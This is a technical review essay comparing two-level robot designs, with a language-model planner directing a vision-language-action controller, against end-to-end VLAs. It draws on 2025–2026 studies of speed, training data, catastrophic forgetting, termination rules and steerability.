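In mid-2026 there was strong evidence that language models control movement badly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several models control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The models sent movement commands for the gripper and received new images after each one. The best model succeeded 5.5% of the time, and several never succeeded. No model got a simulated humanoid up from the floor. The simulator paused while the models computed, so slow answers don't explain the failures with the arm.

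The other half of the premise, that language models plan well, is less certain. Ahn and colleagues traced 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model, which often ended long tasks early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave newer models ready-made tools for looking around, moving, grabbing and placing. The models completed structured household tasks, but they sometimes reported successes that had not happened and failed to work through tasks in sequence.

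A good planner above a good controller should also do better than the controller alone. When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA, the combination did far better than the language models alone but worse overall than the VLA alone. Earlier models interfered with the VLA and lost most of its performance. The best models lost only a little and improved results on tasks the VLA could not do by itself.

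Premise 1 is an empirical claim about particular models, so newer models could make it false. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on six tasks with real robot arms, giving partial credit for each stage. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026 and reached 48.4%. It can double only once more before reaching the test's maximum, but a claim about what "language models" can't do may still be out of date within months. The claim also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found in September that GPT-6 Astra outscored 40 trained robot policies on a simulated benchmark, while GPT-5.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time through the same interface.

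A defender of the premise can still reply that the gap between planning and movement has narrowed but not closed. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, the models usually identified the right next step. They lost points because they missed grasps, used up their 40 actions, or knocked something out of reach. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts, and the stronger models did so in about a third of theirs. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a related weakness. Frontier models succeeded 20% of the time when they set joint positions directly and 40% when they wrote out several frames of movement at once. But they produced similar displacements however long the movement was supposed to take, which suggests that they handle timing poorly.

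### Premise 2: speed

A two-minute task at 50 commands a second involves 6,000 control decisions. A planner that acts every 8 seconds, the standard setting in Hu and colleagues' experiments, makes 15 decisions in the same time.

Berman and colleagues put the speed of current models at 0.2 to 0.4 answers a second without extended reasoning, or 2.5 seconds per answer at best. At that speed, 6,000 separate answers would take more than four hours. Fifteen would take 37.5 seconds, and a controller could keep the body moving in the meantime. Legged robots need still faster control, which Berman and colleagues estimate at about 83 commands a second in real time, roughly 200 times the models' top speed.

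This arithmetic assumes one command per answer, but a model can avoid the problem by producing a chunk of several commands at once. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 125 lasts 2.5 seconds, which is the time the model needs to produce the next one. The whole task then takes 48 answers with no pauses. But the robot would always be acting on old information, because each chunk would start 2.5 seconds after the image it was based on and end 5 seconds after it. This delay may be acceptable for an arm bolted to a table on which nothing else moves, but a humanoid that had begun to fall would hit the floor before the correction arrived.

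A language model can also write the fast controller as a program. Three Claude models did this for a simulated four-legged robot and kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, close to the length of the test. This approach needs no trained controller but still operates at two speeds, since the program makes the rapid decisions and the model revises the program between attempts.

Like the first premise, this one depends on the state of the technology. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the largest version of RT-2 produced one to three commands a second on four AI chips outside the robot. Later VLAs are much faster. Even a large model that answered instantly might not be enough on its own. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton whom Williams interviewed, says GPT-6 Astra is far too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need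 a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

### Premise 3: data

One part of the data premise is that robot demonstrations are scarce. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that there is 10,000 to 100,000 times less robot training data than internet text. Fu, in a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, adds that the data is expensive to collect and tied to particular hardware. A model that learned only from robots would therefore know very little about groceries, so it makes sense to take that knowledge from a model trained on text.

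Language models may ease the shortage of robot training data. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), frontier models control a robot directly to produce demonstrations without a human operator. Even a slow model could be useful for this, because it can make many attempts and pass on only the good ones. This would provide more training data for fast controllers, which would help two-level systems as much as competing designs.

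The second claim is that training a VLM on movements damages abilities it already had, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured this with POPE, a test that asks whether a named object appears in a picture. After training on robot data, one model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and is weak evidence of how much it could still recognise. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions during training did not prevent the decline.

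Forgetting can be avoided, however. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes movements in words, so that the robot data resembles the data the VLM was first trained on. Training can then leave the original weights almost unchanged. In visual question answering and more than 800 trials on real robots, the resulting model kept the VLM's core abilities.

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, repair the damage afterwards. They take a VLM and the VLA made from it, subtract the weights of one from those of the other, and split the difference in each layer into components Δₖ. The merged layer is

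θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σₖ αₖ Δₖ,

where each αₖ is a number between 0 and 1. If every αₖ is 0 the layer is the original VLM's, and if every αₖ is 1 it is the VLA's. A short optimisation finds values in between that preserve both answers and movements.

The original VLM scored 53.8% on a test of questions about pictures, and π0.5, a VLA built on it, scored 8.2%. The merged model scored 48.7%, and its success rates on three sets of simulated robot tasks stayed within three percentage points of π0.5's. It recovered less of the VLM's ability to answer questions about robot scenes, such as the state of an object, scoring 32.3% against the VLM's 44.4%. The method also worked less well on a second VLA, which lost eight or nine percentage points on each set of robot tasks. Still, these results show that one set of weights can hold both abilities, so a separate planner is the simplest way to protect a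 model's reasoning from robot training but not the only way.

### Premise 4: search

With only two choices at each decision, 15 decisions allow 32,768 different sequences, and 6,000 decisions allow so many that the count has more than 1,800 digits. A planner can therefore usefully compare possible futures over 15 decisions but not over 6,000.

Sutton and colleagues show the saving in a small simulated world of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent can move one cell at a time, or use options that take it from anywhere in a room to one of the room's two exits. It plans by value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes how good each cell is:

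Vₖ(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) Vₖ₋₁(s′) ].

Here r(s, o) is the expected reward while option o runs from cell s, and the sum over all cells s′ averages the old values of the cells where the option might end. The factor p also includes a discount for the time the option takes. Correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round with single steps, but by a whole room per round with the exit options, and after two rounds with those options the agent had the best route from every cell.

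The goal in that example was a hallway. When Sutton and colleagues moved it to the middle of a room, the agent could not reach it with the exit options alone and also needed primitive, single-step actions. More generally, restricting an agent to a set of options may rule out the best possible result, which primitive actions can achieve given enough computation. SayCan has the same weakness, and Ahn and colleagues name the range of its skills as its main bottleneck. Adding more options may not solve the problem, because a planner then has more to consider at each decision and may become slower.

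Options can also become the wrong choice when circumstances change. If Alice is walking to the office for the iPods and Bob tells her that he has them, she should stop walking. Sutton and colleagues allow for this by comparing the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again at every step. They prove that switching whenever the second value is higher never makes the agent worse off on average. But a language model is too slow to make this comparison at every step. A robot therefore needs a faster test for when to interrupt an option, or it will continue until its planner next runs.

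A more basic objection is that a trained controller doesn't search at all. A VLA maps each image to a movement it has learned, so the number of possible sequences doesn't matter while it runs. Hu and colleagues accept that a "perfect" VLA would make a planner almost pointless. But the number of sequences still matters during training, because the demonstrations would have to cover long tasks in all their combinations. Most demonstrations are short, and a planner can combine short skills in orders that no demonstration contains.

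### Premise 5: reuse

SayCan gives direct evidence that engineers can change one level without changing the other. Ahn and colleagues replaced its language model, PaLM, with an older one, FLAN, and left the skills alone. Correct plans fell from 84% to 70% and completed tasks from 74% to 61%, so the better language model improved the robot's performance without any new robot training. They also added skills for opening and closing drawers. The planner chose correctly for all 21 new requests, but the robot completed only 33% of them because the drawer skills were unreliable.

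A further step is to use one planner for several bodies. *RACAS* (Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which controls diverse robots. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that general-purpose agents may soon be able to use any robot as a tool, though they are currently less reliable than established robotic systems.

But a planner has to account for the robot's body. Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depended as much on the robot and the control interface as on the model. In SayCan, the success estimates contain the information about the body, and without them the planner did badly on exactly the instructions that depended on the robot's situation. A robot with different abilities would need new estimates, even if the language model stayed the same. General knowledge, such as that a spill calls for a sponge, would carry over.

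Some VLAs can also be reused across robots. Octo, for example, can control several kinds of robot with one network. The planner's advantage is that it needs little or no new training for each robot, provided that someone has already built a controller that accepts its instructions.

### Two speeds, with or without words

Premises 2 and 4 of the argument directly support making decisions at two speeds, because both are about how often the agent has to decide. By themselves, they give no reason to train the two levels separately or have them communicate in words. Helix, for example, uses two speeds, but its levels are trained together and don't communicate in words.

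Premise 3 comes closest to supporting separate training, since it gives a reason to keep robot data away from the weights used for reasoning. TwinBrainVLA does this within a single network that contains two copies of the same VLM, one frozen and one trained on robot data. At every layer, the trained copy can draw on the frozen copy's internal activity, without any text passing between them. On four simulated tasks with one choice of VLM, the pair averaged 58.4%, against 52.5% for a VLA built from a single copy. The pair's extra size probably doesn't explain the gain, because a single VLM of more than twice the size averaged only 44.8%.

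Premise 5 requires a message format that stays the same when the planner or the body changes. English is convenient because every language model already uses it, but a position in centimetres would also work. Premise 1 is a reason to use two different mechanisms, but only while the best available planner remains a poor controller.

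## One level or two, compared under equal conditions

When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA, the combined system did worse overall than the VLA alone. In June 2026, Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that adding a planner helped on long tasks. They kept the controller and the task prompt the same throughout. The VLA alone succeeded 25% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% under a planner with simple default settings and 67% under a planner with the best settings they had found.

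### The control loop

Hu and colleagues describe all two-level systems with a single loop:

1. The program takes an observation from the cameras.
2. It may convert the images into another form, such as a text description of the scene.
3. It adds the result to a memory, which may hold the whole run or only the last few steps.
4. The planner, a VLM, receives the memory and the overall instruction and writes one short command, such as "pick up the red cube".
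5. The controller, a VLA, receives the command and the latest images and outputs a movement. The robot moves, and new images arrive.
6. The program checks the termination rule. Until the rule is met, step 5 repeats with the same command. After that, the program goes back to step 1.

Together, the two models form one policy over movements:

π(a | o₁, …, oₜ, I) = ∫ π_VLA(a | oₜ, l) · π_VLM(l | m, I) dl, with m = mem(φ(o₁), …, φ(oₜ)).

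In this formula, a is a movement, I is the overall instruction, oₜ is the observation at time t, and l is a command from the planner. The function φ is the conversion in step 2, mem is the memory in step 3, and m is what the planner receives from it. The integral sums over the possible commands, weighting each by the probability that the planner writes it. Suppose the planner writes "pick up the red cube" with probability 0.8 and "pick up the blue cube" with probability 0.2. If the controller reaches left with probability 0.9 for the first command and 0.1 for the second, the robot reaches left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

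The formula describes the moment when the planner has just chosen a command, l. The command then stays fixed until the termination rule, β(oₜ, t), ends it. As in π0.5, the instruction affects the movements only through the command, so the controller can't correct a command that misstates the instruction.

### Three systems with one controller

The main experiments used a simulated ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot. Short tasks, such as "Put the banana in the bowl", were about as long as the demonstrations used to train the VLA. Long tasks combined several such movements, as in "Put all the cubes into the green cup". Reasoning tasks described their goal indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each of the three types had five tasks, with 200 trials per task and a limit of two minutes per trial.

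| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 fruits |
| Naive two-level system | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 fruits |
| Tuned two-level system | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 fruits |

The naive planner made no difference on short tasks, which have few steps to separate. On long tasks it added 15 percentage points, and better settings added another 27. The planner helps in a different way on reasoning tasks. One of them, "Put the item that monkey can eat into the bowl", has the same scene and goal as the banana task, so the planner only has to reword the instruction. Two of the five reasoning tasks also require moving several objects, so the average for this class partly reflects task length.

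The tuned system had help that a robot in a real kitchen would not have. Its planner received data from the simulator on which objects were touching, and a success detector used the same kind of data to detect when a command was complete. The planner also had notes from ten earlier attempts at the same task. Hu and colleagues chose the system's settings based on results from these same tasks, which probably raised its scores a little further. The naive system had none of these advantages, so its lead over the flat policy is better evidence that a planner helps.

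A real ALOHA robot had to place fruits on plates of matching colour. Here the tuned system used no simulator information and located objects from camera images. In one run it recovered after misplacing a fruit. It placed four times as many fruits as the flat policy, but only three more than the naive system, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The planner was Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, and the controller came from the same family as π0.5. In each of three tasks, the robot had to put two objects in a basket. The instructions described the objects indirectly, for example as "the condiment you would put on a hot dog" followed by "the drink you would pour over cereal". The flat policy succeeded in 43.3% of trials, the naive system in 70.0% and the tuned system in 83.8%. The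 ranking therefore doesn't depend on Google's models, although these tasks also favour a planner because the instructions need interpreting.

### What made the difference

To find out which settings mattered, Hu and colleagues changed one part at a time in a standard system. Its planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash with "thinking" switched on, so it reasoned at length before answering. Its controller was a 3-billion-parameter version of Gemini Robotics On-Device. The planner received a scene description that included contact data and a memory of the last three steps, and it issued a new command every eight seconds.

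| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| *Planner:* Flash-Lite, no thinking | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Flash-Lite, thinking | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Flash, no thinking | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Pro, thinking | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| *Controller:* 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| The same, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
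| *Termination:* success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Planner's own time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| *Observation:* images only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Images and plain description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Images, description and object positions | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| *Memory:* lessons from earlier episodes | 79.5% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

**The planner.** With thinking on, the smallest planner, Flash-Lite, did at least as well as the largest, Pro. Thinking added 17 points to Flash-Lite's score on reasoning tasks but less than one point to Flash's. With thinking off, Flash scored 13 points more than Flash-Lite on these tasks, so a larger model and more reasoning may partly substitute for each other. On LIBERO, planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3%, which is no clear trend given the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that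 tabletop tasks require little knowledge, and that a larger planner might help more with something unfamiliar, such as a new coffee machine.

**The controller.** Tripling the size of the controller improved results in all three classes. Fine-tuning the small controller on demonstrations from the simulator used for the test made it worse, and its success rate on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. Hu and colleagues think it lost steerability, the ability to follow new or differently worded instructions. In the LIBERO version, fine-tuning π0.5 on a single instruction lowered the two-level system's success rate from 73.3% to 32.0%. A planner writes commands in its own words, so the controller has to follow phrasing that wasn't in its training data.

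*Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies this loss directly by fine-tuning π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of one task at a time. After learning "stack blue block on green block", the model still put the blue block on the green one when told to do the reverse, and its attention stayed on the blue block under both instructions. A model that had only seen the right-hand cup go into a box kept reaching for that cup when told to take the left one.

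Their remedy has two parts. During training, a penalty keeps the visual part of the model close to its original state. At run time, the program uses the contrast between the new instruction and the trained one. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps, and the program computes the direction of each refinement twice, once for each instruction. It then combines the two:

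v = v_trained + w (v_new − v_trained).

If w is greater than 1, the result goes beyond v_new, further from the trained habit. On four tasks that required a new location, the robot succeeded in 0 of 80 trials with the first part alone and in 51 of 80 with both parts.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured steerability by changing the goal in scenes already familiar to the controller. With ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 reached the new goal in only 24.8% of trials. They then cut its demonstrations into short segments, labelled each with a planner-style command, and added a small set of extra weights for each type of action, such as grasping or pulling. This raised the success rate to 54.8%. The controller in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026)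 is also trained on many kinds of command so that it can follow planners.

Hu and colleagues found that a text description of the scene helped the planner only if it contained extra information. A plain description made no difference on short tasks and lowered success on reasoning tasks by six points. Adding object positions that a VLM had marked in the image gave better results than images alone on short and long tasks, but not on reasoning tasks. Contact data from the simulator helped in all three classes of task. The images already showed where the objects were, so the gain from written positions suggests that the planner used the images poorly.

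The planner performed almost equally well whether it remembered one, three or five steps, or the whole episode. Lessons from earlier episodes helped more. After ten attempts at a task, a VLM summarised what the controller could do in two or three short notes, which raised scores by about eight points on both long and reasoning tasks. The notes may have helped the planner choose commands that the controller could follow. But they came from practice on the same task, so the improvement doesn't show that lessons carry over to a new one.

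The results on memory within an episode apply to tables where everything is in view. Lei and colleagues tested a real robot arm on a task in which the same scene appeared at different stages and called for different actions. A fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 20 trials because it could not distinguish the stages. Under a planner that tracked completed stages, the retrained controller succeeded in 13 of 20.

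Hu and colleagues' standard system scores 52.4% on long tasks in most of their experiments but 58.2% in the one on memory length, and they don't explain the difference. Gains of about five points on long tasks, such as the one from the success detector, are therefore less certain than the small margins of error suggest.

### When the controller hands back the decision

A termination rule that waits too long leaves the robot working on a command it has already completed or can't complete, while one that interrupts too often wastes model calls. Hu and colleagues compared a fixed timer, a success detector, and a time estimate the planner wrote alongside each command. The estimate worked worst, probably because a VLA takes a varying amount of time to carry out the same command. The success detector beat the timer on long and reasoning tasks. On short tasks, all three rules gave similar results.

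When the timer interval was very long, tasks with several steps ran out of time. Shorter intervals generally improved success but required more model calls, one for each decision. Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds as a compromise.

Their success detector was a VLM that received images and information from the simulator. It counted "pick up" as complete, for example, only if the object was touching the gripper and no longer touching the table. To see how much its accuracy mattered, Hu and colleagues corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of its answers. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, wrongly reporting success did much more damage than failing to report it, presumably because the planner moved on before the current step was finished.

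Missed successes did less damage partly because the errors were independent. If the detector misses half of all successes at random, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 32. On a real robot, an arm that blocks the camera could cause the same error at every check until the arm moves. The robot would then stay on the completed command for a long time, as it does when a timer is too long.

*TGPO* (2026) also relies on the simulator's state to determine when an action is complete. A real robot needs another source of evidence, and Lei and colleagues get it from the controller. Twice a second, their VLA outputs its next movements and a progress estimate between 0 and 1. In training, the correct value is the share of the demonstration that has passed, so halfway through a grasp it is 0.5. In their example, a value above 0.90 ends the command. If the estimate stops rising, as it does after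 a missed grasp, the program calls the planner for a new decision. The system needs no extra model call until a command has finished or gone wrong.

*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a system for playing open-world video games, adds a check against false reports of success. The VLA stops when a detector signals that the command is complete or when a set budget runs out. The program then examines current and recent images before it accepts the result. It moves on if the command succeeded, retries if the problem looks fixable, and makes a new plan if retrying keeps failing or the scene has changed substantially. A mistaken signal from the detector therefore does not by itself send the agent on to the next step.

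### If the controller were nearly perfect

Hu and colleagues use "perfect" VLA to mean a model that can carry out any instruction directly, which would make a planner almost pointless. For example, such a model would have to know that a lime is the sourest fruit on the table and work out the order in which to move several objects, so planning would still take place inside the VLA.

They think a more realistic prospect is a controller that almost always succeeds at short commands but can't handle long or indirect ones. To imitate it, they wrote a script that reads the simulator's state and moves the robot almost without error. The script carries out a command if it recognises the verb and the objects, and otherwise does nothing. On a set of difficult long tasks, the full two-level system succeeded about 95% of the time. Removing the scene description, removing the memory, or using the naive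 planner lowered success, in the worst case to nearly zero.

A better controller therefore didn't make the planner's settings less important. But the drop to nearly zero probably exaggerates their importance. When the planner uses a word outside the script's vocabulary, the script produces no movement, and a planner without a memory may repeat the same command until time runs out. A capable VLA would probably act on an unfamiliar phrase and could sometimes succeed.

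### Where other comparisons disagree

Lei and colleagues also tested a planner above ordinary VLAs, on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-Long. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they found no benefit.

| Controller | Alone | Under a planner | Retrained for short commands, under a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77.2% | 77.0% | 82.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.0% | 80.2% | 95.6% |
| π0.5 | 92.4% | 80.4% | 97.2% |

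The controllers' training is the most likely explanation. Lei and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on demonstrations of these same tasks, so the planner replaced instructions from their training with unfamiliar commands. Hu and colleagues tested their VLA on tasks much longer than its training examples, which left more room for a planner to help. On a second benchmark, a planner raised OpenVLA's success rate from 1.9% to 13.8%. Berman and colleagues similarly found that planners helped most on tasks the VLA could not do alone.

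Retraining also accounts for most of the improvement in the last column. The retrained π0.5 scored 96.0% without a planner, and adding the planner raised that by only 1.2 points. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the complete system succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, compared with 10 of 60 for a π0.5 fine-tuned on the same number of demonstrations. That comparison both changes the controller and adds a planner, so it doesn't show how much the planner contributed.

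In *VLA-OS*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built three designs from the same components and trained them on the same data: a flat policy, a single network that also learned to predict plans, and separate networks for planning and control. On LIBERO-Long, they scored 66.0%, 73.3% and 74.2%, respectively. On four other benchmarks, both designs with planning beat the flat policy by three to eight points and scored within two points of each other. These results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' conclusion that planning helps, but they give little reason to prefer two networks to one. The separate networks also trained and ran more slowly.

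The planner in the best two-network version produced text, positions in the image and a predicted image of the scene a few steps ahead. When it produced only text, as Hu and colleagues' planners do, the system scored 63.5%, slightly below the flat policy. The two groups' results may conflict less than they appear to, because Gao and colleagues used a language model with only half a billion parameters and trained it on 500 demonstrations. A large pretrained VLM probably writes better plans.

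The best single-network version on LIBERO-Long learned to predict plans during training, which improved its policy even though it wrote no plans at run time. Black and colleagues found something similar with π0.5 when they kept the part that produces movements and changed what chose its subgoals. The complete π0.5 did best, even beating a version in which a human expert chose the subgoals. The runner-up had no planning step at run time, but its training had included examples of subgoals. Part of the benefit of planning can therefore come from training data, without a planner at run time. Hu and colleagues did not test whether training data alone could provide this benefit. GPT-4, with no robot training, was the worst planner in the π0.5 comparison. However, Hu and colleagues' results show that newer VLMs can be useful planners without robot training, so GPT-4's poor result is weak evidence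 about current models.

Hu and colleagues used only static scenes and assumed that delay was not critical. *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) shows how delay can matter on a real robot. It compares a flat policy, a two-level system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directs the same kind of controller, and a single model that chooses at each step whether to reason or act. The robot had to cook tomato and egg, prepare a hotpot and mix cocktails. The single model succeeded 87% of the time, against about 63% for the two-level system and 57% for the flat policy. With 60 trials per system, the gap between the last two could be due to chance.

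The planner sometimes gave impossible commands, such as adding green onion when there was none. It also detected mistakes late. When an oil bottle slipped from the gripper, the planner reported it only after the arm had reached the pouring position, where recovery was difficult. After such errors, the two-level system recovered in 7 of 12 cases, the flat policy in 8 of 14 and the single model in 8 of 10. The single model also caused delays, because the robot paused for two or three seconds whenever the model reasoned.

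In moving scenes, a fast controller can make up for some of this delay. HiRT, for example, uses a slow VLM to guide a fast visual policy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that HiRT doubled the control rate and raised success on tasks with moving scenes from 48% to 75%, while success on static tasks stayed about the same. Tests with static scenes can therefore miss both the drawback of a slow planner and one of the main benefits of running the planner and controller at different speeds.

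## What end-to-end training gains and gives up

In most of these comparisons the controller was a VLA, so even the robots with a separate planner relied on end-to-end training for their movements. A designer has to decide how much of the controller to train together and whether to use movement errors to train the part that chooses subgoals.

### How a VLA is made

The VLA began with *RT-2* (2023), which Google's engineers made by further training an existing VLM on robot data. According to Lee, human operators produced this data by remotely controlling 13 robots in three test kitchens. Over 17 months, the operators used them to perform more than 130,000 tasks, such as opening drawers and picking up objects. That is roughly 20 demonstrations per robot per day.

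Each moment of a demonstration supplies a training example, which pairs the camera images o and the instruction ℓ with the operator's next movements A. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to maximise the average of

log π_θ(A | o, ℓ),

so that the operators' movements become as probable as possible. This method, imitation learning, needs no reward and no model of physics, but the robot can only imitate what the examples contain.

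RT-2 outputs movements as strings of numbers, so it can predict one token after another, like the vision-language model it was built from. This keeps training simple, but generating tokens one at a time is slow, and the tokens describe movements only coarsely.

π0.5 avoids both problems at run time by using flow matching, which turns random noise into a whole chunk of movements in a few steps. During training, Black and colleagues mix a demonstrated chunk A with noise ω:

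x = τA + (1 − τ)ω.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. The network receives the mixture, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict ω − A, the direction from the demonstration towards the noise. At run time it starts from noise and takes ten steps in the opposite direction. Suppose the right movement is 3 cm and the random starting value is −1 cm. The direction is −1 − 3 = −4, so each step adds 0.4 cm, taking the value from −1 to −0.6, then −0.2, and eventually to 3. The right movement is unknown at run time, so the network estimates the direction again at every step.

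The random start is useful because a task often has several good solutions. If half the operators reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, a network that predicted the average would hit the cup. With flow matching, some starting values lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand one. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π0.5 that also uses flow matching to produce its movements.

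Tokens make training faster and flow matching makes the finished model faster, so Black and colleagues use both. Training minimises

H + α ‖ω − A − f(x, o, ℓ)‖²,

where H measures the errors in the predicted text and action tokens. The function f is the direction predicted by the action expert, the smaller set of weights that specialises in movements. For the first 280,000 training steps α is 0, and the model learns movements only as tokens. Black and colleagues then add the action expert, set α to 10 and train for another 80,000 steps. The finished model sends target positions for the arms, grippers and torso at 50 Hz, along with speeds for the wheeled base. Simple motor controllers follow these targets, without any path planning or collision checks.

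The training data is also much more varied than RT-2's robot demonstrations. It includes about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but this made up only 2.4% of the first-stage examples. The rest included data from other robots, labelled subgoals, and web images with captions or questions.

### The case for training everything together

A message between modules can leave out something the controller needs. Ai and colleagues give the example of "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A single network has no hand-made message between modules, so it can't lose such details that way.

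*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj et al., 2026) concludes that agents that combine images and text inside the model generally outperform those that first turn images into text. This is only suggestive, because the surveyed systems differ in many other ways. The argument is also weaker against a two-level robot whose controller is a VLA, which has its own camera images and can locate the handle in them.

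Another advantage of joint training is that errors in the movements can improve perception. Suppose perception turns an observation o into a message m = g(o; θ), and control turns the message into an action a = f(m; φ). If L measures how far the action is from the demonstrated one, the correction to the perception weights θ is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂m · ∂m/∂θ.

When m is a vector, all three factors exist, so training on an error in the movement also changes how the network perceives the scene. A word such as "mug" can't be changed slightly, so if m is a word, the middle factor is undefined and the correction reaches the controller but not the perception module. Engineers then have to guess which details matter. They might train the perception module to name and outline mugs, and find out later that the gripper needed the angle of the handle.

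In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer fairly direct evidence for this. They fine-tuned two robot models on the same data, adjusting either the whole model or only the part that generates movements. Adjusting the whole model worked better. They think a pretrained VLM's internal features don't clearly separate situations that call for different actions, and that training on movement errors makes the VLM learn to separate them. Adjusting the whole model also changes many more weights, which may account for some of the difference.

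Joint training also lets one model learn from very different kinds of data. In a well-known RT-2 demonstration, a robot moved a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in its robot data. Lee quotes Karol Hausman, then on the RT-2 team, describing this as the moment "where it clicked for us that it could actually work". A modular robot could do the same if its planner recognised her and directed the controller to move the can to the right-hand picture. The demonstration therefore shows that a model can retain knowledge from the web after robot training, but not that the task requires a single network.

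In the π0.5 experiments, removing the web data made no significant difference to the robot's performance on four household chores, but made it significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of object it had never handled. Removing the data from other robots made it worse on both tests. Black and colleagues also varied the number of homes and other locations in the data from 3 to 104. With all 104, the model did about as well in unfamiliar test homes as a model that had trained on data from those homes. Models trained only on the mobile robots' data did much worse, even when that data came from the test homes.

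However, it is not always best to let every correction reach the whole model. In π0.7, the action expert can use everything inside the VLM, but its flow-matching errors correct only the action expert, because training blocks those corrections from reaching the VLM. The VLM learns about movements only by predicting action tokens, which Ai and colleagues describe as comparatively stable.

### What the training costs

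Imitation learning works best with good demonstrations, so engineers usually discard failures and clumsy attempts. Ai and colleagues keep them and label each one with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time, they prompt the model for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. This makes more of the data usable, but people have to label quality and mistakes.

A pretrained model doesn't necessarily learn a new task quickly. Sui, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Grounding to Manipulation*, collected 163 demonstrations of a robot arm picking a screwdriver out of clutter, in a setup unlike any in the main public dataset. They fine-tuned two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, and trained two smaller policies from scratch. The VLAs needed many more training steps than the smaller policies to reach similar accuracy, and their results varied more.

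**Long tasks.** Sui and colleagues also list success rates for VLAs fine-tuned and tested on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that Hu and colleagues used. The middle column below averages the rates for LIBERO's three sets of simpler tasks.

| Model | Simpler tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 (flow matching) | 97.1% | 85.2% |
| π0-FAST (tokens) | 93.9% | 60.2% |
| OpenVLA | 84.1% | 53.7% |
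| NORA, one action at a time | 83.5% | 45.0% |
| NORA, in action chunks | 85.0% | 63.0% |

Every model does worse on long tasks, but the drop ranges from 12 to 38 points. π0 and π0-FAST score within four points of each other on simpler tasks and 25 points apart on long ones. For NORA, a small open VLA, producing actions in chunks added 18 points on long tasks. Some of the weakness therefore comes from how a model produces its movements and could be fixed without adding a separate planner. Training details matter too, since Lei and colleagues measured 77% for OpenVLA on the same long tasks.

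Unlike these models, the VLA that Hu and colleagues tested had not trained on long tasks, and its success rate fell even more. A model that receives only recent images may also be unable to tell which steps it has finished, so π0.7 includes a video-history encoder inside the network.

**General reasoning.** Black and colleagues kept web data in both stages of training, partly to preserve the VLM's existing knowledge. The data evidently preserved some knowledge that the robot uses, since π0.5 chose worse subgoals without it and had more trouble with unfamiliar objects. But when Aissi and colleagues tested π0.5, it had lost most of its ability to answer general questions about pictures, so the web data apparently did not preserve that ability.

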